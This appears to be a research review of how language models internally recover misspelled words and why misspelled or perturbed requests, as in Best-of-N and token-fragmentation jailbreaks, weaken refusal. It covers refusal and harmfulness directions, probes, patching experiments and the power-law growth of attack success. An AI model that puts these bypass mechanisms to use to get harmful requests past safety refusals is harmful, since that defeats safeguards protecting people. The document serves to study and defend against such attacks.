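When a researcher splits "garden" into gar/den, the split keeps all six letters in order, and they spell only one word. The misspelling "gareen" isn't a word, so a model has to find a word with similar spelling, and "garden", "green" and "careen" are all candidates. If a typo produces a real word, as when "trial" becomes "trail", the spelling doesn't reveal the mistake.

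A typo also makes the fragments less useful for identifying the word. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the second piece clearly identifies the word. A typo can break up that piece and leave fragments that the model has rarely seen together.

### Recovering words with one typo

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their word-splitting experiment on Llama 2 7B with typos. They took words that are normally one token and swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. "Development", for example, became de/vel/p/oment, de/vel/oment or dev/elf/op/ment. As before, they counted a word as recovered at a layer if the vector at its last fragment was closest to the correct word's embedding.

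| Share of words recovered | Correct spelling, unusual split | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| At the best layer | over 80% | about 40% |
| In at least one layer | 93.2% | 66% |

In both cases the rate began to rise after about layer 4, peaked around layer 15 and then fell. Both methods cut words into two to five tokens, so the gap probably comes from the wrong letters rather than the number of tokens.

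The MLP outputs pointed to the right word a few layers earlier than the full vector did. They did so in at least one layer for 70% of the misspelled words, so the model may retrieve some words that never dominate the full vector. The newer models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B recovered more misspelled words than Llama 2 7B.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers look for the word. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of reading concepts from a model's vectors, including one test with typos. The "nearest embedding" method in the table below resembles Kaplan and colleagues' test, but counts a word as found if it is among the ten closest tokens. The paper's own method, also called iLens, runs the chosen vector through the model's remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position, then looks for the word among the ten highest-scoring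 tokens. The figures are averages over all layers.

| Model | Nearest embedding | iLens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 89.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.1% | 20.8% |

Gemma probably scored 0.1% because it soon stops representing words in the same form as its input embeddings. It can't have lost nearly every word, because iLens found many of them in the same model. The very high scores may overstate how much rebuilding took place. In OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5 9B, the nearest-embedding method first found the target at about a tenth of the model's depth on average. A misspelled fragment's embedding may already resemble that of the correct word, leaving the model little to rebuild.

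So Kaplan and colleagues' 40% is not a reliable estimate of how many misspelled words Llama 2 understands. Their comparison with correctly spelled words is more informative, because they used the same model and method for both.

### Where the damage begins and where it shows

Failing to recover a word matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied school math problems that models solved in normal spelling but failed after typos, swapped capitals or other noise. They copied activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the failed problems the model then solved.

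Copying activations worked best in the early layers. In Llama 3 8B, the effect peaked at layer 1 and lasted until about layer 8. In Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model, it was strongest in layers 1 to 8. In Qwen2.5 14B, copies in the first third of the layers rescued 73% of the failed problems, compared with 42% in the last third. Random activations rescued about 20%, so almost any disturbance could reverse some of the model's failures.

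The timing fits a failure of word rebuilding, since a clean vector inserted early gives every later layer the right word. But a typo in a mathematics problem can also damage a number, and inserting a clean vector early would repair that too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on words.

Labiosa and colleagues measured how far the noise moved each layer's average vector, and compared the problems the model still solved with those it now failed. In Phi-3.5, the shift was almost the same for both groups through layer 14 and differed most in layers 28 to 32. An early fault can therefore go undetected until later layers use the result.

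How far typos move a model's internal vectors is a poor predictor of how much understanding it loses. In a test, three other kinds of typo moved Llama 3 8B's final-layer vectors about four or five times as far as Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved with normal spelling, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72% of its own.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

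If models correct typos internally, some of their components might specialise in it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for such components in ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The models had to name the word that matched a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word.

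They also needed to separate the typo from the change in tokens. "Youneg" becomes you/neg, so for comparison they gave the model the correct word as y/oung, which has the same number of tokens. For each neuron n, they calculated

score(n) = activation with typo − the larger of (activation with normal text, activation with split text)

A neuron that responds to any split word gets a low score. The researchers called the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and set their outputs to zero. The table shows the results for five of the models. Accuracy on the normal definitions was 1.00 before the neurons were zeroed because of how the researchers chose those definitions.

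| Model | With typo, intact model | With typo, neurons removed | Normal text, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Removing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most 3 points in every model except the smallest Llama, so the typo neurons matter. They also do more than correct spelling, since removing them lowered accuracy on normal text at least as much as on misspelled text in seven of the ten models. The three exceptions were all Qwen models. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

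The results for attention heads are weaker. The researchers selected as "typo heads" the 1.5% of heads whose attention patterns changed most in response to typos. Most of these heads spread their attention more widely when the input contained a typo. Removing them from Gemma 2 9B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 0.93 to 0.81, but removing random heads lowered it to 0.76. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was 0.67 after removing typo heads and 0.33 after removing random ones. Removing typo heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in the smallest Gemma model and two smaller Qwen models. In the Llama models, removing either kind left almost no correct answers, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

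The selection method also can't distinguish a component that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts, because it selects components whose behavior changes. One of the typo heads it selected in Gemma 2 9B normally tracks sentence boundaries, and the researchers concluded that the typo had merely disturbed it. Another linked words with related meanings, which could help the model work out the misspelled word.

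### Attention drawn to the fragments

Zhu and colleagues propose a different account of why typos lower accuracy. They argue that broken words draw attention away from useful parts of the prompt, which they call attention diversion. When one word in ten had a letter swap, misspelled tokens received 10% of all attention in Llama 3.1 8B and 31% in Qwen3.5 9B. In one mathematics problem, fragments received 67% of the attention in four of Llama's middle layers, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

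The average accuracy of four open models across four tests fell from 0.74 with normal spelling to less than 0.40 with 30% of the words misspelled. Filler words, which barely lower accuracy, also received little attention.

The diverted attention may help the model. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended words. That is plausible, but their rule selected unusual tokens, not specifically misspelled ones, so it may also have reduced attention to important words that were spelled correctly.

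In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues took problems with swapped letters and supplied the attention scores from the clean prompt, the embeddings of the clean tokens, or both. In Llama 3.1 8B, clean embeddings alone recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Clean attention alone made the accuracy loss 41% worse, because the model then attended to the right positions, but those positions held the wrong tokens. Supplying both recovered 71% of the lost accuracy in Llama, 54% in Mistral 7B and 45% in Gemma 2 9B. The result for Qwen3.5 9B was too uncertain to interpret.

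When the researchers replaced the misspelled words' tokens with the original ones, accuracy returned to normal in all four models, as it had to, since the models were then reading the original prompt. This confirms that the typos had harmed only the input, but it doesn't show that a model can undo them.

Typos seem to divert attention regularly, but the amount diverted also doesn't predict the damage well. Llama gave more attention to fragments on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, than on mathematics, yet lost far less accuracy. In mathematics, it mattered more whether the typo hit a number. Models got 77% of previously solved problems wrong when it did and 33% when it didn't. In another test, misspelling the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21 points, while misspelling an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5, although both drew attention to the fragments.

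### Correcting the text first

Zhu and colleagues also built an automatic corrector that saw only the misspelled prompt. It flagged suspicious words and replaced each with a common dictionary word that differed by one or two letters. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time. This is close to the 66% that Kaplan and colleagues found inside Llama 2, but the figures are unrelated because the corrector is a separate program, while Kaplan and colleagues studied the model's internal vectors.

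The corrector didn't reliably raise accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and test, and it lowered accuracy in one. A wrong correction can do more harm than a typo because it looks like an ordinary word, while the fragments of a misspelled word signal that other readings are possible.

Llama 3.1 8B did no better when it rewrote the prompt to correct the spelling before answering. Rewriting recovered half of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys in mathematics, but none of the accuracy lost to swapped letters. On BoolQ with mistyped keys, rewriting lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.13 because the model changed parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

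### Letters or context

In "She watered the gadren", a model could identify the last word from its letters or guess it from "watered". Most typo experiments leave both clues in place, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

Kaplan and colleagues normally gave Llama 2 the 100 tokens that came before each word. Word recovery was only slightly lower without them, which suggests that the model gets most of the information from the letters. *Word Form Matters* similarly found that context played only a minimal role with scrambled words, though it tested only Llama models and no other kind of misspelling.

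Results on correctly spelled words also suggest that the model uses letters first and context later. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on isolated split words. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, where little information from the sentence had reached the word's last fragment, the probe worked almost as well on words in sentences as on isolated ones. It worked much less well in deeper layers, where more context had arrived.

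Context could still matter more than these measurements suggest, because they examine the vector at the misspelled word, which can draw only on the text up to that point. In "The gadren was full of roses", the helpful words come later. The model might compute the intended meaning at "roses", or at the end of the prompt, without correcting the vector at "gadren".

The typo-neuron study suggests that the middle layers use the wider sentence to correct typos, because all the models had many typo neurons there and earlier research had linked those layers to context. The researchers never changed the sentence around a typo, so they couldn't test whether the models used context to correct it. The iLens method has a similar limit. It keeps more context out of a vector after the chosen layer, but can't remove the context already in it.

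Context often can't correct a number with swapped digits. If 48 apples becomes 84 apples, the result is still a normal number, and usually nothing else in the problem reveals the original. Even when context helps, it may indicate only what kind of word belongs there. In "She watered the gadren", for example, "watered" fits a lawn as well as a garden.

A direct test would put the same misspelling into a sentence that makes the word easy to guess and one that doesn't, then replace the word with a blank in both. The blanks would show how much the model can guess from the sentence alone. None of these studies ran that full comparison.

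### What an answer reveals about a harmful word

Best-of-N is a much harsher test than a single typo. It alters nearly every longer word, usually in several ways, so the words that might provide context are misspelled too. None of the recovery rates above come from text like this, so they probably overstate how often a model recovers each word in a Best-of-N variant.

A model can fail to recover some words in a misspelled request and still identify its topic, because several words may indicate that topic. Suppose a request has three key words and the model recovers each with probability 0.66, independently of the others. It has a 96% chance of recovering at least one, but only a 29% chance of recovering all three. The model could often identify the general subject while missing the detail that makes the request harmful.

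A specific, relevant answer shows that the model recovered the idea somewhere in its computation. If someone asks for a "chcoolate caek" recipe and gets instructions for a chocolate cake, the model can't have treated the misspelled words as noise. A less specific answer would prove less. Instructions for an unspecified kind of cake, for example, would show only that the model had understood "caek" or guessed it from "recipe".

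The same reasoning applies to successful jailbreaks, but these are a selected sample. Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it contained information relevant to the request, which excluded most variants that the model had misread. Suppose a model misreads 70 of 100 variants of a request and gives useless replies, then reads the other 30 correctly, refusing 28 and answering 2. It recovered the request in both successes, but in only 30% of all variants. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to examine the failures too and separate refusals from misreadings.

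A successful answer also doesn't show when the model recovered the harmful concept, or how strongly. An early layer might have rebuilt the harmful word completely, or a later layer might have inferred it from the rest of the request. The model could also have recovered it after starting to reply. If the reply begins by restating the request in normal spelling, every later token can draw on that copy. The harmful concept could then have been only weakly represented when the model chose its first few tokens, which matter most for refusal.

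None of these studies directly measured how well models recover misspelled harmful words. Kaplan and colleagues used words from Wikipedia, the typo-neuron study used dictionary definitions, and the others used mathematics problems and similar tests. The results might differ for harmful words. Some are rare technical terms that tokenizers always split, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models were more likely to treat rare words as nonsense. Safety training might also make models more sensitive to certain harmful words, even when misspelled.

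Researchers could test this by applying the same perturbations to harmful and harmless words of similar length and frequency, then measuring recovery at every layer. They would need to include variants the model refused or misread, not just those it answered.

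## Why a model may understand a misspelled request and still not refuse it

A model that reads a misspelled request correctly may still answer it, because recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. Researchers can measure each step inside open models, though they have mostly studied requests with normal spelling.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in the residual stream that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

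r = average vector for harmful instructions − average vector for harmless instructions

Subtracting the averages tends to cancel out features that both groups share. If vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0). The averages differ only in the first number, so r points along that dimension.

The vectors came from the template tokens, which a chat system adds after the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Each combination of layer and template token gives its own r, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and chose as the refusal direction the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

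They then removed the direction from every vector, at every layer and position, with the same kind of subtraction that Yang and colleagues used to remove words. In the two-number example, (3, 7) becomes (0, 7). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the change, and they refused far fewer after it. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

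These tests show that the direction affects refusal, but other signals may affect it too. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench's test requests when it had no system prompt, but to 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

Later work also found that refusal involves more than one direction. In a 2025 study, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found that a group of directions controlled refusal better than a single one (as described in Kumar and Ahuja, 2026, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*).

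Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a model may even compute a refusal that it never expresses. They added a direction associated with a compliant personality to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer. When they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, the rate was still only 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 instead raised the rate to 65.5%. The compliant direction therefore seems to interfere with refusal after the model has computed it.

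Zhong and Li also restored refusal to 96.8% by removing the compliant direction at layer 20, but they had added it at the same layer, so the removal mostly cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

### The harmfulness direction

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that models usually refuse with harmless ones that they usually answer, so the direction they found could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by also studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

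Researchers compared the model's internal vectors at two positions: the last token of the request, such as the question mark in "How do I bake bread?", and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens. At the last token of the request, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request.

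The post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* explains why these positions were chosen. Models refused much less often without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms partly at those tokens.

Adding either direction to a harmless request can cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

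A reader of the post objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly make the model produce words associated with refusal. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of a request, but it doesn't establish what the refusal direction represents.

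*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. A measurement at layer 12 might therefore fail to distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that is about to refuse.

A model may also have several harmfulness directions instead of one. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, and that these directions can reflect superficial wording instead of meaning. A typo in a request could therefore change the measured harmfulness without changing the model's judgment.

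### Four possible explanations

Misspelling could prevent refusal in at least four ways. The model might lose the harmful concept entirely. It might recover the concept too weakly or too late to affect the decision to refuse. It might recognise the request as harmful but still not refuse. Or the typos might shift the model's internal vectors more or less at random, and some shifts might move a request across the boundary between refusing and answering.

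These explanations predict different measurements inside the model.

| Explanation | Recovery of the harmful words | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lost | Low | Low | Low |
| Recovered too weakly or too late | Partial, or only in later layers | Low at first, possibly rising later | Low |
| Recognised but not refused | High | High | Low |
| Random displacement | Similar in answered and refused variants | Little change on average | Scattered, sometimes below the threshold |

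Random displacement also predicts that changes will sometimes produce refusals as well as prevent them, and that changes unrelated to spelling will work too.

A small but consistent weakening of refusal could make random displacement much more effective, so the explanations can work together. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above zero, and a plain request scores 3. If misspelling changes the score by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1, about 0.13% of misspelled variants will score below zero. If misspelling also lowers the average score by 1, the share rises to about 2.3%, or about 17 times as many.

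### Where mismatched generalization fits

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, in which an attacker makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

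Random misspelling gives the model no new instructions, so mismatched generalization fits it better. Geh and colleagues' claim about canonical tokenization applies this idea to token boundaries. For spelling, the idea would mean that a model learns to understand many spellings of a harmful request but to refuse only the usual ones.

Mismatched generalization describes a gap left by training, so it doesn't fully determine what happens inside the model. It most naturally predicts that the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. The gap could also appear as late recovery, if safety training taught the model to respond only to a harmful concept already clear in certain layers. Mismatched generalization can't explain cases in which the model never understood the request.

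Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found no deliberately fragmented prompts among 30,000 examples from three public datasets used for safety training. Their search probably didn't miss many, because in a check it caught at least 99% of prompts fragmented as heavily as those in their attack. Companies' private training data could still contain such prompts.

Missing examples may not be the whole problem, because adding them didn't reliably fix it. Li and colleagues trained models from five families on fragmented prompts. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies, stopped the attack in three families, but the models also refused more harmless requests. Direct preference optimization didn't work reliably in any of the three families where the researchers could test it cleanly. The distinction is therefore hard to teach with the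 small training updates they used, but the results don't show whether a developer could do better by including misspelled requests throughout safety training.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that jailbreak techniques that fail individually can succeed when combined, and presents this as further support for mismatched generalization. But a combination also changes the input more than any one technique does, so random displacement could produce the same result.

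### Evidence from reworded requests

Most measurements of harmfulness and refusal under attack involve rewording, invented personas or computer code rather than misspelling, so they show which failures are possible but not which one typos cause.

Chua and colleagues examined successful prompts from three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and measured the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27. A persona attack left harmfulness high and lowered refusal, so the model apparently recognised the harm without refusing. Disguising requests as code lowered both. An attack that rewrote requests in less suspicious language lowered harmfulness but left refusal high, even though the model answered.

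That last result conflicts with the paper's general conclusion that successful attacks lower refusal before the reply begins. It may be another sign that one direction doesn't fully capture refusal. The low harmfulness is also ambiguous. Rewriting a request can make it less harmful, so the model may have judged the new version correctly.

Chua and colleagues then measured both directions while the model was replying. Harmfulness and refusal were high again for the persona and rewriting attacks, and moderately high for the code attack. The model therefore seemed to recognise harmful content while writing it, but it had already started to answer. This supports the idea that recognition can come too late, at least for rewritten and coded requests.

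Training models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions became active together, both before and during the reply, reduced the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This is what should happen if a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing makes models vulnerable. However, the training also taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests, which could account for part of the improvement.

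A change in word meaning can also delay a model's recognition of a harmful request. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) describes experiments in which context gave harmless words a harmful meaning. That meaning appeared only in later layers, and the models failed to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found more evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing. Refusal was low across several kinds of jailbreak, but measured harmfulness remained high for some of them. The harmfulness measurement correctly identified 75% of the persuasive rewordings that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. For the remaining quarter, the model may not have recognised the harm, or the measurement may have missed it.

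Another way to separate harm from refusal uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It found some features that affected refusal for every kind of harm tested, and others specific to particular kinds.

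The harm features helped activate the refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues turned down the harm features, they measured a suppression rate of 48% for the refusal features in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they turned down random features. They also found that reworded requests and adversarial suffixes (strings of text added to a request) suppressed refusal features. This could happen because the model recognises harm only weakly or because recognition no longer triggers refusal, and the suppression alone doesn't show which.

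Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should explain each jailbreak individually, because attacks may work in different ways. Their method compares a successful jailbreak with the original request that the model refused. At each step, it copies one feature at a single token from the original into the jailbreak, choosing the one it estimates will do most to restore the refusal. On a Llama chat model, an average of six changes was enough to make the model refuse, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

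The most useful changes were at the request's tokens in the early layers and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. But Kumar and Ahuja could restore refusal at either stage, so we can't infer where the failure began from where a repair works.

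### Does refusal depend on alarming words?

If models refused mainly because certain words look dangerous, misspelling those words might be enough to prevent refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested the role of such words by comparing four groups of 120 correctly spelled requests. The groups were harmful requests with alarming words, harmful requests without them, harmless requests with them, and harmless requests without them. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but contains the alarming word "kill".

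Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of those without. Using logistic regression, Kwon estimated that harmful meaning raised the log-odds of refusal by 5.12 and alarming words raised them by 2.20.

Neither number is a precise measure of the effect. The model refused every harmful request, so an ordinary logistic regression would keep increasing the coefficient for harm without limit. The reported value of 5.12 must partly reflect how the software restricted that increase. The figure for alarming words depends on two groups of harmless requests that came from different datasets, so some of the difference between 59% and 8% may come from the requests' style or subject matter.

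A second model, SmolLM2 1.7B, is a better test because it didn't refuse every harmful request. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words.

Both models therefore responded mainly to harmful meaning, so misspelling is unlikely to work only by hiding alarming words. But the harmful requests without alarming words were spelled normally, while Best-of-N alters nearly all the longer words, including those that aren't alarming but would still reveal the harm.

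### Evidence from misspelled requests

Li and colleagues searched for small character changes that split safety-related words into fragments, and tested them on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. With these changes, the first token of the reply was no longer a refusal for 80% to 100% of the HarmBench requests that the models had previously refused.

Only 48% of those replies were harmful. In some of the others, the model may have misread the request, which would fit the loss of the harmful concept. Others may have been vague answers or refusals with unusual openings. The harmful replies must have another explanation, because the model had recovered enough of the request to answer it. A search for effective changes also finds failures that random misspelling would rarely cause, so these percentages don't apply to Best-of-N.

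Li and colleagues used activation patching to trace the disrupted refusal signal to roughly the last 30% of the layers. Refusal may fail after the model has rebuilt the misspelled words, which mostly happens much earlier. The typo may also cause early damage that has its clearest effects in later layers, as Labiosa and colleagues found with mathematics problems. The patching result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because copying a normal late-layer vector into the end of the prompt could restore refusal in either case.

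*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far ordinary typos, such as hitting a neighbouring key, turned the vector at the misspelled token. It used only typos that didn't change the number of tokens in the word. Across three models, the average turn was between 43° and 56°. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

Typos therefore interfere most with measurements taken close to them. David and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's turn. With false alarms held at 1%, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts in normal spelling and 85.4% after an average of 3.3 changes to letters, capitals or punctuation, mostly near the end of the prompt.

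Most of the missing information was still available to the model. When the researchers added about 30 tokens of neutral text after the prompt and retrained the probe to read the last added token, it detected 98.7% of the misspelled malicious prompts. A drop in measured harmfulness at the end of a misspelled request may therefore be temporary and doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept.

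Heavier misspelling is closer to what Best-of-N produces. With a typo in every second word, detection from the end of the user's turn fell by 6.9 percentage points, while detection by a probe that used attention to combine information from the whole prompt fell by 3.8 points. David and colleagues also describe a test in which Yu and colleagues altered the harmful keywords in AdvBench requests, and a probe's accuracy on four models fell from about 95% to about 80%. The harm signal seems to weaken as the typos become heavier or more targeted, but it doesn't disappear.

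David and colleagues compared replies to normal and misspelled versions of the same prompts. An automated judge found that the models had preserved the intended meaning in 94.6% of cases. Among 294 pairs of replies to harmful requests, 15 changed from refusal to compliance when the prompt was misspelled, and 12 from compliance to refusal. Most of the changes towards compliance occurred with the heavier typos.

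Random displacement predicts this, but the similar totals don't mean typos were equally likely to cause either change. If the models had originally refused most of the requests, the 12 new refusals came from a much smaller group than the 15 new answers. The experiment also used each model's most likely token at every step, so random sampling didn't cause the changes.

Misspelling may also push the vectors in a consistent direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that typos in Korean questions shifted the models' vectors in a characteristic way, whether or not the models answered correctly. If English typos cause a similar shift that slightly reduces refusal, then typos do more than add random noise. David and colleagues propose testing whether typos share such a direction and whether adding it to the vectors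 of correctly spelled text would reproduce the typos' effects.

### Why tokenization can't be the whole cause

Hughes and colleagues showed that Best-of-N also worked on pictures of normally spelled requests and on spoken requests. In those experiments, no text tokenizer split the harmful words into unusual fragments, so repeated random changes can get past refusal without broken text tokens.

Fragmented words could still be the main reason misspelling attacks work on text, even if attacks on images work for a different reason, such as less safety training on images. The success rates can't be used to test this, because there is no common scale for comparing a change in spelling with a change in background colour or pitch. The simplest explanation for all three kinds of input is that each change keeps enough of the meaning while moving the input away from what safety training covered.

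Changes other than misspelling can also weaken refusal. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues found that adding a single character could be enough. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that neutral instructions reduced refusal in models of several types and sizes, with evidence in Qwen3 1.7B that they changed how the model represents refusal. An extra instruction also gives the model something else to do, so the reduced refusal could reflect competing objectives as well as displacement.

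*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) found that random changes to the embeddings can also defeat refusal, and Biroli's experiments with noisy embeddings support this. These results are the clearest evidence for displacement, since the tokens stay the same and only the vectors move. But noise in the embeddings could also make the harmful words harder to recognise, so the results don't rule out weak recovery.

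Li and colleagues' results suggest that the displacement caused by misspelled text isn't entirely random. When they altered selected words, they traced the disruption to the safety-related ones. If any disturbance worked equally well, it wouldn't matter which words they changed. But altering an important word might cause a larger disturbance, so a fair comparison would need alterations that cause internal shifts of the same size.

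### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the explanations by measuring word recovery, harmfulness and refusal together in many variants of the same request. Li and colleagues have done at least part of this, by linking fragmented words to lost refusal and tracing the disruption through the layers. A full test would also need to include ordinary random variants that the model refused or misread, and measure at each layer:

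- how closely the vector at the end of each important word matches the correctly spelled word
- harmfulness at the end of the request and at the template tokens
- refusal at the template tokens
- harmfulness and refusal again during the reply

The model should answer each variant several times, because a single reply can succeed or fail by chance. The researchers could then compare variants that the model often answers with those it almost always refuses. If word recovery and harmfulness are equally high in both groups, but refusal is lower for the answered variants, the model is recognising harm without refusing. If word recovery is also weaker or later for the answered variants, the problem begins earlier, when the model recovers the words. Biroli's probe could predict success from the end of the prompt, but when a probe is trained on success alone, we can't tell which of these differences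 its predictions depend on.

Matching token positions between variants would be difficult. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) warns that character changes can alter which tokens in the perturbed text correspond to those in the original, so a difference between the two versions' vectors may partly come from misaligned positions. Kumar and Ahuja handled prompts of different lengths by repeating or skipping vectors from the original request. For misspelled requests, comparing the last fragment of each word would be more accurate, because the words stay in the same order. The template tokens are identical in every variant, so they don't need this matching.

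The measurements would also need to work on misspelled text. Researchers calculate the harmfulness direction from normally spelled requests, so typos might lower a request's score along it even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Applying the same typos to harmless requests would help check for this. If the scores fell by the same amount for both kinds of request, the model could still distinguish them.

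Researchers could then test cause and effect by changing the model's internal vectors. In variants that the model answers, they could replace the early-layer vectors of the misspelled words with those of the correctly spelled words. If refusal returned, the damaged words had contributed to the failure. If it didn't, researchers could strengthen the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. This should make refusal more common if the signal was weak, but have little effect if the model had already recognised the harm. Random changes of the same size would be a control, because under the displacement explanation they should also restore refusal in some variants.

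## How repeated attempts produce a power law

Details inside the model may explain why one variant succeeds where another fails. The steady growth in success over thousands of attempts can be explained more simply by how much requests differ in difficulty.

### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described the attack success rate well for most models:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

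Here N is the number of attempts per request, a and b are constants that differ between models, and the logarithm is natural. The left side is large when the model has answered few requests and falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%. Its plot against N is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic.

Two published results are enough to estimate the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.892 to 0.248. This gives

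b = log(0.892 / 0.248) / log(10,000 / 100) ≈ 0.28

a = 0.892 × 100^0.28 ≈ 3.2

With these values, the formula predicts a success rate of about 63% after 1,000 attempts, which matches the published figure.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list constants fitted to the recorded runs. The last column of the table below shows the factor by which −log(ASR) shrinks when the number of attempts grows tenfold.

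| Model | a | b | Reduction per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 2.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 2.5 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 3.1 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 2.0 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 1.8 times |

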